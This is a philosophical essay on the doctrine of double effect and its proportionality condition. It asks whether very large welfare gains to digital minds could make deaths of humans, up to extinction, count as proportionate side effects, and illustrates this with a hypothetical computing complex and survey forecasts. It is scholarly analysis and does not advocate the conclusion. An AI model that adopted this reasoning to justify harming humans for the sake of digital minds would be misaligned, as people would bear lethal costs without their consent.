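# Double effect and proportionality when harm to humans would bring vast benefits to digital minds

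## What does double effect permit, and who are the digital beneficiaries?

The doctrine of double effect holds that an agent may sometimes cause a serious harm, even a death, as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, although it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine over several centuries, and many trace it to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century argument that killing in self-defence can be permissible. It has since spread well beyond theology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist invoked it in a 1997 US Supreme Court decision to justify giving dying patients pain relief that might shorten their lives.

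Double effect permits a harm only if the good is proportionate to it, so a trivial benefit never excuses a death. People who apply this condition usually have goods on a human scale in mind, such as one patient's relief or an earlier end to a war. Digital minds, which run on computer hardware, might one day enjoy benefits so large or so numerous that almost any harm to humans would look small in comparison. Whether such harm would count as proportionate depends on what "proportionate" means and on whether benefits to different minds can be added together.

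### The four conditions

The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), gave a formulation that philosophers still quote. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The action in itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
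3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is "a proportionately grave reason for permitting the evil effect".

The standard illustration compares two wartime bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, foreseeing that the blast will kill civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy government into surrendering. Suppose both raids kill the same number of people and shorten the war by the same amount. Many people still judge that only the tactical bomber may go ahead, and defenders of the doctrine use the four conditions to explain why.

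The first condition concerns the kind of act. Neil Roughley points out in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* (2007) that "the act itself" cannot mean the bare bodily movement, because pressing a bomb-release button is morally neutral whoever does it. He takes the phrase to mean the act as the agent intends it. On this reading, the tactical bomber's act is destroying a factory, which is acceptable in a just war, while the terror bomber's act is killing civilians.

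For the second condition, suppose all the civilians had left the night before. The tactical bomber would still have achieved her aim, but the terror bomber would have failed, because bombing an empty city frightens a government much less.

The third condition concerns how the act brings about the good result. In the terror raid, the deaths cause the surrender, whereas in the tactical raid the loss of the factory causes it and the deaths contribute nothing. Roughley thinks this condition adds little, because a harm that the agent chooses as a means is already one she intends, and the second condition has ruled it out. He argues that the condition gives bizarre verdicts if it is read as being only about what actually causes the good result. Suppose the tactical bomber hits a munitions depot, and the enemy surrenders only because children died in the school next door. On that reading, the raid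 was wrong because the deaths turned out to be the means to peace, but it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. It is more sensible to read the condition as being about the agent's plan.

That leaves the fourth, the proportionality condition. A tactical bomber can satisfy the first three however little her target matters. If she flattens a shed holding a few rifles and a thousand people live around it, she still intends only the destruction of the shed, and their deaths still do nothing to bring it about. What condemns her is that the shed was not worth it. (Most versions of the doctrine also require her to look for a less harmful way of doing the job.)

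Philosophers have long disagreed about how close a harm must be to what an agent wants before it counts as intended. Jonathan Bennett observed that the terror bomber does not strictly need anyone to die. He needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, so perhaps he intends only that. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's case of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. The cavers have dynamite, and it would be ridiculous for them to claim that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and not to kill him. The question is much easier for harms such as pollution from a power plant, because the operators would get everything they want even if nobody lived downwind.

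### Doing harm and allowing it

The distinction between means and side effects is easily confused with the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Howard Nye's *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* separates them with two cases. In the first, a doctor has a supply of a life-saving drug that could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, and she gives it to the five. In the second, a doctor withholds the drug from a patient with an old strain of a disease in order to learn, by watching him die, how to cure five people who have a new strain. Both doctors let a patient die, but only the second uses the death as a means of saving the five, and most people find the second doctor's conduct much worse. Together with the two bombers, who both do harm rather than allow it, these cases cover all four combinations of doing or allowing harm,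 as a means or as a side effect.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Doing harm** | The terror bomber kills civilians to force a surrender | The tactical bomber kills civilians while destroying a factory |
| **Allowing harm** | A doctor lets one patient die to study the disease | A doctor lets one patient die because the drug went to five others |

An agent who kills people as a side effect does not intend the harm, which makes the act easier to justify, but still does harm rather than merely allowing it, which makes it harder to justify. Nye doubts that the lack of intent helps as much as people suppose. He imagines five drowning people who can be reached only by driving over someone trapped on the road, which would kill that person as a side effect. Nye finds this about as abhorrent as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley so that his body stops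 it. Anyone who shares that reaction has to explain it. Perhaps proportionality demands more than a net saving of lives, or perhaps there is a separate constraint on doing harm, which applies whether or not the agent intends it.

### Absolute and comparative forms

The traditional Catholic form of the doctrine absolutely prohibits killing an innocent person as a means, however great the good that would result. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends this form using natural law theory, which grounds morality in basic human goods such as life, knowledge and friendship. Moschella holds that choosing to destroy one of these goods, even regretfully and for a further end, is always wrong because it sets a person's will against that good.

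She cannot extend the same prohibition to side effects, because every choice does some unintended damage. Turning down dinner with friends to finish a paper, for example, damages those friendships a little. A ban on all such damage would leave nobody able to act, so absolute prohibitions can cover only what people intend. Side effects need the more flexible test of proportionality.

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of double effect without the absolute prohibition. He distinguished direct harmful agency, in which the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves her purpose, and it harms them, from indirect agency, in which she harms people without using them in that way. This gives Quinn an answer to Bennett. The terror bomber may not need the civilians dead, but he does need them under his bombs,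 which makes his agency direct.

Under Quinn's principle, an agent needs "a stronger case" for direct agency than for equally harmful indirect agency, other things being equal (quoted in McMahan 1994, *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*). Direct agency adds to the harm an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

The contrast can be put in notation if we assume that all goods lie on a single scale, which Moschella denies. For a given harm *H*, let *s*(*H*) be the smallest good that would justify causing *H* as a side effect, and *m*(*H*) the smallest good that would justify causing it as a means. Quinn claims that *m*(*H*) is greater than *s*(*H*). The absolutist claims that *m*(*H*) does not exist when *H* is the death of an innocent person. For example, if saving five lives were enough to justify causing one such death as a side effect, a follower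 of Quinn might require saving fifty to justify causing it as a means. The absolutist would not allow it as a means however many lives it saved.

This difference appears mainly when the goods are enormous, because a large enough good could exceed any finite *m*(*H*). Someone who accepts Quinn's form and believes in astronomically large benefits therefore has to worry that those benefits could justify killing as a means, as well as causing harm as a side effect.

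Fischer and colleagues dispute Quinn's comparison with a case in which a bomb is about to destroy some valuable books in a library. In one version, the agents send Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, they move it themselves to the table where Mary is working, and it kills her there. Only the first is direct agency, yet the two seem equally hard to justify. But the example weakens Quinn's comparison less than it appears to, because no collection of books is worth Mary's life. Both acts are far from justified, and that could be true even if one needed a stronger justification than the other.

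The two forms do agree that *s*(*H*) is greater than zero. A side-effect harm needs a justification of the right size, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neat example of one that lacks it. A doctor gives a dying patient in severe pain a dose of morphine, foreseeing that it will hasten death. Another doctor gives a lethal dose to a patient with kidney stones. The second doctor also intends only to relieve pain, and the death is no more his means than it is the first doctor's. He passes every condition but the fourth, and what he does is indefensible, because relief from kidney stones is not worth a life. (The example is schematic. The same entry reports a consensus among palliative care specialists that opioids, given properly, rarely have this side effect.)

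Hardly anyone disputes that the doctrine should include a proportionality condition, and even Roughley, who rejects the doctrine, calls the condition uncontroversial. It is much less clear what the condition requires. Some critics complain that it is vague, and that any principle brought in to settle a particular case ends up providing the whole justification. Mangan warned that the doctrine is no "mathematical formula" and that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases. People can usually rely on judgment when considering wartime raids and hospital wards, but they have had no practice judging goods millions of times larger than any they have met.

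### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the most developed account of where such goods might come from. A digital mind, as the paper uses the term, could be an AI system or an emulation of a human brain, and it could have experiences, desires and interests that matter morally in their own right. Shulman and Bostrom assume this without trying to prove it, and a footnote states their assumption that AI of a suitable design could be conscious. The question about double effect likewise concerns what would be permissible if digital minds had welfare, and nobody has shown that they do or will.

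Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They distinguish it from a super-patient, whose interests count for more than a human's because it has a higher moral status. A super-beneficiary's interests can have the same weight as anyone else's.

In a well-known 1974 precursor to this idea, Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. Utilitarians judge acts by the total well-being they produce, so they would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to such a monster, which Nozick thought unacceptable.

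Derek Parfit replied, in effect, that a large population could take the place of Nozick's utility monster. We can scarcely imagine a single life millions of times more worth living than the best human life, but we can easily imagine millions of lives. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could surpass humans in both ways, and they list nine routes to superhuman welfare without sorting them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they conflate one individual outweighing a human with many individuals doing so collectively. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being, yet the first route on their list is about numbers. The objection is fair, and the distinction matters here because someone who refuses to add up benefits across individuals can dismiss a billion small gains, but can't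 on the same grounds dismiss one individual who stands to gain a billion times as much.

Copying is the simplest way to create more digital individuals. Software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does over centuries. Even a few expensive early minds could soon become a vast number. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is another instance, copying adds experience without adding individuals.

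Digital minds can also be more numerous because they cost less to support. They need no food or housing and do not fall ill, and their hardware is likely to become far cheaper than a human body. In a hypothetical example from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. The same energy could presumably keep a single digital mind running for ten years, so low running costs can allow longer lives as well as more of them.

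**More for each individual.** The most straightforward way for one mind to gain more is to run faster. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people do. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. They argue that this subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life brings. Running faster takes more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to the speed. Unlike copying, it can benefit a mind that already exists, so the gain does not depend on creating anyone new.

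Boredom, satiety and tolerance limit human enjoyment. A designer could loosen these limits so that a digital mind spent far more of its time in states humans reach only briefly. More speculatively, the designer could create pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce. The argument is that evolution selected more strongly for intense pain than for intense pleasure, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating affects those chances nearly as much per second. An engineered mind need not inherit this imbalance, and could find its pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are unpleasant.

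The remaining routes depend more on one's theory of welfare. If welfare is getting what one wants, a designer could build minds with wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, though many philosophers would not count such wants. Giving minds superhumanly strong wants is a shakier proposal, because in standard utility theory the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a thousand leaves its choices unchanged, so comparing agents requires some further common scale. If welfare includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of them.

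The more efficient kind of super-beneficiary to build depends on whether welfare or cost grows faster as minds get larger. A given budget would produce the most welfare if spent on huge numbers of tiny minds when cost grows faster, or on a few gigantic minds when welfare does. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the optimum were a human-sized mind.

They also warn that people who reject utilitarianism should not feel safe. Even if nobody violated any moral constraint, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid or natural resources. Double effect also leaves humans exposed to harm. Its defenders forbid killing people as a means to a super-beneficiary's welfare, or at least require a much stronger justification for it. But suppose that people die because they live next to the facility that powers such minds, and that its builders could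 find no safer way to run it. These deaths are side effects, so under the doctrine causing them is wrong only if the good is too small.

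## How could vast digital benefits make almost any side-effect harm proportionate?

Someone who wants to defend such a facility, however many of its neighbours die, can argue from five premises:

1. The welfare of digital minds matters morally.
2. Any gain in their welfare is a good that can help to justify a side-effect harm.
3. Gains to different individuals add up, and the total decides whether a harm is proportionate.
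4. For every harm, there is some finite ratio of good to harm that is enough to make it proportionate.
5. The total gain to digital minds could be as large as one likes.

If all five are true, then for any side-effect harm to humans, some gain to digital minds would make it proportionate. That includes harms that hardly anyone would permit, such as the death of everyone in a city.

Premise 1 can hold even if a year of digital life counts for less than a year of human life. Shulman and Bostrom do favour a principle that gives two beings the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, whether they run on neurons or on chips. But suppose digital welfare has only a thousandth of the weight of human welfare. Justifying a given harm then takes a thousand times as much digital welfare, and there may well be that much. Blocking the argument at this point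 would require giving digital welfare no weight at all.

Premises 2 and 3 are easier to attack. One might deny that creating a happy mind is the kind of good that excuses a death, or that small pleasures could ever add up to such a good. But utilitarians and some others accept both premises.

Many people who reject utilitarianism are committed to premise 4. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Moderate deontologists add that a large enough good can override the prohibition, and *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that on their view this is true of even the most serious constraints. If a large enough good can justify killing people as a means, then presumably it can also justify killing them as a side effect. Absolutists about intended killing also accept that some goods justify some side-effect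 deaths. They could consistently hold that nothing would justify wiping out humanity, even as a side effect, but they would have to add that limit to Mangan's four conditions.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used similar reasoning about the distant future, where the number of potential beneficiaries is also enormous. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* describes them as appealing to the principle that moral constraints and personal prerogatives tend to become insignificant by comparison when the stakes are high enough. The wording quoted in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity* is more cautious, because it covers only choices in which "there are no serious side-constraints". Even so, this limit offers little protection to people living beside the facility, who would have to find a serious constraint that covers side effects. A commenter on the post attributes a different reply to Mogensen,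 that perhaps benefits add up when we rank outcomes but not when we work out what we have most reason to do. This reply amounts to denying premise 3.

### The required ratio

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually take the proportionality condition to ask whether the size of the benefit adequately offsets the extent of the harm. Let *B* be the total benefit, *H* the total harm, and *k* the required ratio of one to the other. The harm is proportionate if

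*B* ≥ *kH*

Both totals have to be in the same unit, such as years of good life. If *k* is 1, any good at least as large as the harm justifies it. A higher *k* gives the potential victims more protection. Quinn's form of double effect needs two values of *k*, a lower one for which *kH* = *s*(*H*) and a higher one for which *kH* = *m*(*H*).

If *B* has no upper limit, no finite *k* can ensure that a harm stays disproportionate. Suppose each of *N* digital minds gains an amount *b*, which can be any amount greater than zero. The total benefit is then *Nb*, and the harm becomes proportionate once *N* reaches *kH*/*b*. That number is finite for any finite *k*, so a large enough population will always reach it. Raising *k* from 10 to 10 million only multiplies the necessary population by a million. Letting *k* rise with the severity of the harm, so that a death needs a higher ratio than a broken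 arm, doesn't help either, because the same reasoning applies to each harm as long as its *k* is finite.

Premise 5 may be strictly false, because the universe presumably can't hold unlimited welfare. But in most cases the argument doesn't need it. If the greatest possible benefit is *B*<sub>max</sub>, requiring benefits to be at least *k* times the harm rules out only harms larger than *B*<sub>max</sub>/*k*. When *B*<sub>max</sub> is astronomically large, there may be no harm that large that humans could suffer.

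One might also doubt that morality works by formula. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina have proposed mathematical threshold functions for deciding when good results override a constraint, and Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, asks whether this is the right approach. Our moral judgments have discontinuities, and there is some merit in the view of people who experience themselves as following a rule rather than calculating. These are fair reasons to doubt that anyone could find the correct *k*. They weaken premise 4 less, because a large enough good will still cross a threshold that nobody can locate precisely or that jumps from case to case.

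### The computing complex

Suppose engineers plan a large computing complex for digital minds. Fumes from its power plant will kill 1,000 people nearby, who would each have lived another 40 years. The engineers have looked for a cleaner design and an emptier site and found neither. They don't want anyone to die, and the complex would work just as well if nobody lived there. They therefore satisfy every condition of double effect except, perhaps, proportionality.

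The harm *H* is 1,000 × 40, or 40,000 life-years. Suppose *k* is 10 for harm as a side effect and 1,000 for harm as a means. These numbers are arbitrary but not especially lenient. With a ratio of 10, the complex would be impermissible even if it saved 9,000 people who had as long to live as the victims. The benefit has to reach 400,000 life-years to justify the deaths as a side effect, and 40 million to justify them as a means.

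The complex comes in four versions, which differ only in the good it does. In version A, a trillion existing digital minds each gain one good minute. In version B, a trillion existing minds escape deletion and live for another 40 years. In version C, a single existing mind gains the equivalent of a billion good years. In version D, the complex creates a trillion new minds that each live for 40 good years.

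| Version | *B* in life-years | *B* ÷ *H* | Justified as a side effect (*k* = 10)? | Justified as a means (*k* = 1,000)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** (a minute each for a trillion minds) | About 1.9 million | About 48 | Yes | No |
| **B** (40 more years each for a trillion minds) | 40 trillion | 1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| **C** (a billion years' worth for one mind) | 1 billion | 25,000 | Yes | Yes |
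| **D** (40 years each for a trillion new minds) | 40 trillion | 1 billion | Yes | Yes |

All four versions pass the side-effect test. Most readers will probably find version A the hardest to accept, because each digital mind would lose at most a pleasant minute if the engineers cancelled the project, while 1,000 people would die if they went ahead. The case for version A depends entirely on adding up tiny gains. Version D depends on counting the happiness of minds that will not exist unless someone builds the complex. Version B avoids both problems, because every beneficiary already exists and has a life at stake.

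Version C doesn't add up gains across beneficiaries, but it assumes that one mind can gain that much. Richard Yetter Chappell gives a reason to doubt this in *Negative Utility Monsters*. He thinks it would be irrational to give up a guaranteed 50 more years of good life for an even chance of either 100 years or instant death, which suggests that 100 good years are worth less than twice as much to a person as 50. Much of what makes a life go well may come from projects that fit into a normal lifespan, with further years adding little. If so, a mind that lived happily for a billion years would gain much less than a billion times the value of one good year. Version C avoids this difficulty by stipulating what the gain is worth rather than how long the mind lives. Someone who thinks that an individual's welfare has a modest upper limit will reply that no mind could gain that much. A case with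 one beneficiary could pass the side-effect test only if the limit allowed a gain worth at least 400,000 good years.

The margin in versions B and D is so wide that the size of the disaster hardly matters. If all of the roughly eight billion people on Earth died with an average of 40 years left, they would lose 320 billion life-years. Ten times that is 3.2 trillion, still far below the benefit of 40 trillion in version B. On these figures, the engineers could permissibly cause human extinction as a side effect of saving a trillion digital minds. Raising *k* a hundredfold, to 1,000, would rule out extinction but still permit up to a billion deaths.

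Now suppose that the engineers could deliver the same benefits only by seizing 1,000 people and taking their brains apart to study the wiring. The deaths would then be a means. A follower of Quinn who sets the ratio at 1,000 would still have to permit this in versions B, C and D, and one who sets it at a million would have to permit it in B and D. Only the absolutist form of the doctrine forbids the killings however large the benefits, and even that form doesn't protect the people downwind of the power plant, because the harm to them is a side effect.

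### How many digital minds might there be?

Numbers much smaller than a trillion would also be enough. At the ratio of 120 to 1 in Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, the energy that would have sustained the 1,000 neighbours for their remaining 40 years could support 4.8 million years of digital life. That is twelve times the side-effect threshold, but well short of the threshold for harm used as a means. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate their worry about state aid with a basic income. A government that distributed it according to how much good it did would end up buying a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

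For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds whose capacity for welfare is at least roughly human. The median respondent gave a 73% chance that such minds will ever exist and a 50% chance that they will exist by 2050.

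Caviola and Saad then told respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. They asked how long it would take from that date until all digital minds together had the same capacity for welfare as various numbers of humans.

| Human population to match | Median answer | Mean, leaving out "never" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
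| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are so much longer because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or millennia. Those who expected fast growth pointed out that whoever can train a digital mind will probably have enough hardware to run many of them. They also estimated that if a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, which they put at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, a trillion of them would need 10<sup>27</sup>. They thought the world might have that much effective computing power by the time the first digital mind appears.

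Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample behind these forecasts probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. A capacity for welfare is also different from a benefit. If a trillion minds existed but gained nothing from a particular computing complex, they would add nothing to *B*.

The respondents were much more sceptical about super-beneficiaries. Their median estimate was that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would have 7.5% of total digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common estimate was zero. Some thought developers would have no commercial reason to build such minds, and others wondered whether the comparison makes sense. If they are right, the benefits would mostly come from large numbers of minds, as in versions A, B and D, and only rarely from a single enormous gain, as in C.

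In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems that display several mind-like traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, leaving open whether they feel anything. One of his methods estimates how widely people would adopt each possible use of such systems, from virtual friends to simulated research subjects. This gives a median of 4.82 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is about 12 billion, and the top of the range is 91 billion.

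His other method starts from the supply of AI chips, and its results depend heavily on how much computing power each digital mind needs, which nobody knows. In an optimistic scenario, 0.1% of the world's AI computing power goes to digital minds and could run about 284 billion of them by 2050, assuming each needs as much as the small language model Llama-2 7B. In another of Shiller's illustrations, each mind needs 10<sup>18</sup> operations for every second of experience, and 0.1% of the computing power that might exist in 2050 would run only about 20,000 minds.

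The argument about proportionality does not depend much on which forecast is right. With Shiller's median population for 2050, each mind would have to gain only about two hours and forty minutes of good life to reach the side-effect threshold, and about eleven days to reach the threshold for means. With his median for 2030, each would have to gain roughly a month to reach the side-effect threshold. Even 20,000 minds would be enough if each gained 20 good years. These figures assume that the systems have welfare, which Shiller's count does not establish. The larger forecasts matter more for larger disasters, because outweighing the death of everyone on Earth by a factor of ten takes trillions of life-years.

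### Accepting the conclusion

Some people will accept the argument and its conclusion. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, see no reason to set *k* above 1, whether the harm is a means or a side effect. They think a ratio of 10 gives the neighbours too much protection, because it would block a complex that did nine times as much good as harm. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if super-beneficiaries already exist, a simple utilitarian view implies that we ought to hand over all our resources to them and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful.

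They don't recommend this, and they suggest that the conflict may be avoidable in practice. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans kept 0.01%, the outcome would be almost as good by utilitarian standards as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might also do at least 90% as well as if they had kept everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. A consequentialist can therefore hope that few real choices will resemble the computing complex. This would not help people who do live next to such a complex if there were no safer way to build it.

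The best case for accepting the conclusion involves relieving suffering rather than making happy minds happier. Chappell imagines a "Negative Utility Monster", a being that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Any resource that would give a human a week's relief from mild suffering would give this being a year's relief from agony. If the resources don't yet belong to anyone, Chappell thinks it very plausible that the being should get all of them. One individual's interests would then outweigh everyone else's combined, which is what people found absurd about Nozick's original utility monster.

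Chappell then supposes that relieving the being means taking resources from people who will die without them. He adds that humanity is about to die out anyway, to set aside concerns about future generations. He grants that it is much less obvious here that we should sacrifice ourselves, but still finds the view perfectly defensible, because death is a great harm but a smaller one than centuries of torture. Those who object may simply be favouring the people who happened to have the resources at the start.

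The same applies to the computing complex. If a trillion existing digital minds were in agony, would remain so for 40 years, and could get relief only if the engineers went ahead, it would be much harder to insist on cancelling the project than when each mind stood to gain a pleasant minute. People who aren't utilitarians can feel this too. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people see no moral reason to create happy lives but strong reason to prevent miserable ones, and that on such views we should accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating digital minds with enormously negative welfare.

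Digital suffering is also plausible if digital minds are possible. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected digital welfare to be neutral or positive overall, but 20% expected it to be negative. They worried that training might be painful, that developers would optimise for usefulness and neglect welfare, and that users would mistreat minds they did not recognise as conscious.

Still, this supports a narrower conclusion than the five premises do. Chappell suggests that we may react differently to the two monsters because benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, a view known as prioritarianism. Someone who for that reason accepts 1,000 deaths to end a trillion lives of torment need not accept them to provide a trillion pleasant minutes, or to fill a new complex with happy minds. Chappell also mentions Theron Pummer's worry that prioritarianism has its own monster, a being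 so much worse off than everyone else that the slightest relief to it could justify imposing great harms on all the rest of us.

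## Did the tradition mean a weighing of total good against total harm?

The formula *B* ≥ *kH* treats proportionality as a ratio between two totals. Catholic theologians wrote about proportion for centuries before they spoke of good effects outweighing bad ones, and some of their successors deny that proportion should mean outweighing. If they are right, someone can accept double effect, including its fourth condition, and still reject premises 3 and 4.

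### Aquinas on excessive force

In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that an act of self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker. He holds that the intended effect determines the act's moral character, so a private person may use force that turns out to be lethal as long as he doesn't intend to kill. But an act with a good intention may still be unlawful "if it be out of proportion to the end", which Aquinas explains as using "more than necessary violence".

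Aquinas compares the amount of force used with the purpose it serves. If a shove would stop an attacker, slashing him with a knife is disproportionate, however much the defender's life is worth. Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*, calls this "act/end proportion", a term he takes from the theologian Brian Johnstone, and contrasts it with the "effect/effect proportion" of later writers, who weighed good results against bad ones.

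Kaczor gives two reasons for thinking that Aquinas was not weighing outcomes. First, Aquinas took Christ's non-violence as his highest ideal, so he thought it better, other things being equal, to refrain from potentially deadly force even at the risk of one's own life. Yet he permitted such force in self-defence, which he would have had to forbid if he required people to choose the greater good. Second, on Kaczor's reading, a person may risk the lives of five attackers, or five hundred, to save his own. Valuing an innocent life above an attacker's would not explain this, because each additional attacker would still weaken the victim's right to defend himself, just when he needed it most.

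Other readers interpret the passage differently. Mangan sees all four modern conditions in it and identifies the ban on excessive force with the fourth. Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, treats excessive force as evidence that the defender meant to kill, which would make the limit a test of intention. Mangan also reports that Vicente Alonso, in a 1937 dissertation, denied that Aquinas was stating double effect, because Alonso thought Aquinas allowed the defender to choose the killing as a means.

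Mangan's identification of the two tests is doubtful, because an act can pass one and fail the other. The doctor who treats kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine might be using the smallest dose that would stop the pain. He would then have used no more than his end required, but the death would still be far too grave a harm for the pain relief to justify.

The engineers of the computing complex have already looked for a cleaner design and a less populated site, so they are doing no more harm than their end requires. They would pass Aquinas's test even if the complex gave just one digital mind one pleasant minute. Taken alone, his limit therefore protects the neighbours less than a weighing test would, and it survives today mainly as a separate duty to minimise harm. Aquinas could leave the value of the end out of his test because he thought self-defence was justified on other grounds,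 but running a power plant has no such justification.

The neighbours also differ from the attacker in Aquinas's example because they have threatened nobody. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas's wider account of innocent life forbids causing the foreseeable death of innocent people, even if one doesn't intend it. If Weiss is right, Aquinas would have forbidden the complex in all four versions. Mangan thinks that Cardinal Cajetan, in the early sixteenth century, was the first to apply double effect explicitly to innocent victims. Cajetan's example was a judge who privately knows that a man is innocent but must condemn him on the evidence in court.

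### Grave reasons in the manuals

Later moral theologians developed the demand for a sufficiently weighty reason in their textbooks. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, a Carmelite at Salamanca, wrote that a person may permit a bad effect if a prudent man would judge that avoiding it would involve grave inconvenience. He required a greater necessity when the evil was worse, more certain, or harder to prevent once the agent had acted. He also held that justice binds more strictly than other virtues, so a reason that excuses causing scandal might not excuse causing a death. He thought it impossible to give more specific general rules.

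Jean Pierre Gury, a French Jesuit whose *Compendium* first appeared in 1850, made proportion a condition throughout moral theology. In Mangan's translation, Gury required a "proportionately serious reason", serious enough that no virtue, such as justice or charity, would oblige the agent to refrain from acting. He explained that natural equity requires us to prevent harm to a neighbour when we can do so without a proportionately serious loss to ourselves.

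This does compare one effect with another, but the effects are the neighbour's harm and the agent's own loss. Kaczor infers that Gury would not have obliged anyone to serve the greater good at grave cost to himself. The language of outweighing came later. Kaczor quotes the Jesuit Gerald Kelly, who wrote in 1949 that the good effect must be important enough to "balance or outweigh" the harm. Mangan published his four conditions in the same year, and his phrase "a proportionately grave reason" fits either approach, since a reason can be grave because much good is at stake or because someone has a serious duty.

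Cataldo reports five standards that the manuals generally used to judge whether a reason was grave enough. All five bear on the complex.

| Factor | In the computing complex |
| --- | --- |
| How bad the effect is | 1,000 people each lose 40 years of life |
| How far it depends on the act | Without the plant, none of them would have died then |
| How close it is to the act | The fumes kill them without anyone else's choice coming in between |
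| How certain it is | The engineers know that the deaths will happen |
| How strong the duty to prevent it is | Whoever runs a power plant has a strong duty not to poison the people next door |

Only the first factor measures an amount of harm, and none measures the good. Certainty is easy to include in a calculation, since a 50% chance of 1,000 deaths can count as 500 expected deaths. The other three factors describe how the agent is connected to the harm and what she owes the victims.

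Someone who likes the formula could treat these three as multipliers on *k*. If each made the required ratio ten times higher, *k* would rise from 10 to 10,000, and the complex would have to provide 400 million life-years. Version A, with its trillion pleasant minutes, would fall far short. The other three versions would still pass, and a large enough benefit would pass however high the multipliers were set.

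Gury's wording suggests another reading. If justice obliges the engineers not to poison their neighbours, the condition fails, and a larger benefit does not obviously release them from that duty. But Gury doesn't explain how to tell when justice imposes such a duty. If it does so only when the benefits are too small, this reading also requires weighing benefit against harm.

### Proportionalism

From the 1960s, some Catholic theologians, later known as proportionalists, put the fourth condition at the centre of morality. Kaczor traces the movement to Peter Knauer, whose *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect* (1967) set out the idea in English. According to Kaczor, Knauer regarded double effect as "the fundamental principle of all morality". In Knauer's view, choosing one value always means giving up another, so every act has some bad effect and needs a reason that justifies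 it.

Knauer reduced the four conditions to one by redefining intention. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life chooses the amputation as a means. In Knauer's terms, the surgeon intends it psychologically but not morally, because he has a "commensurate reason" for it. An agent morally intends a harm only when she lacks such a reason. The second and third conditions therefore depend on the fourth, and Knauer thought the first was unnecessary.

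This would remove the extra protection against being used as a means. If the engineers had a commensurate reason to take 1,000 people's brains apart, Knauer's principle would treat those deaths like deaths from fumes. In the earlier notation, *m*(*H*) would equal *s*(*H*).

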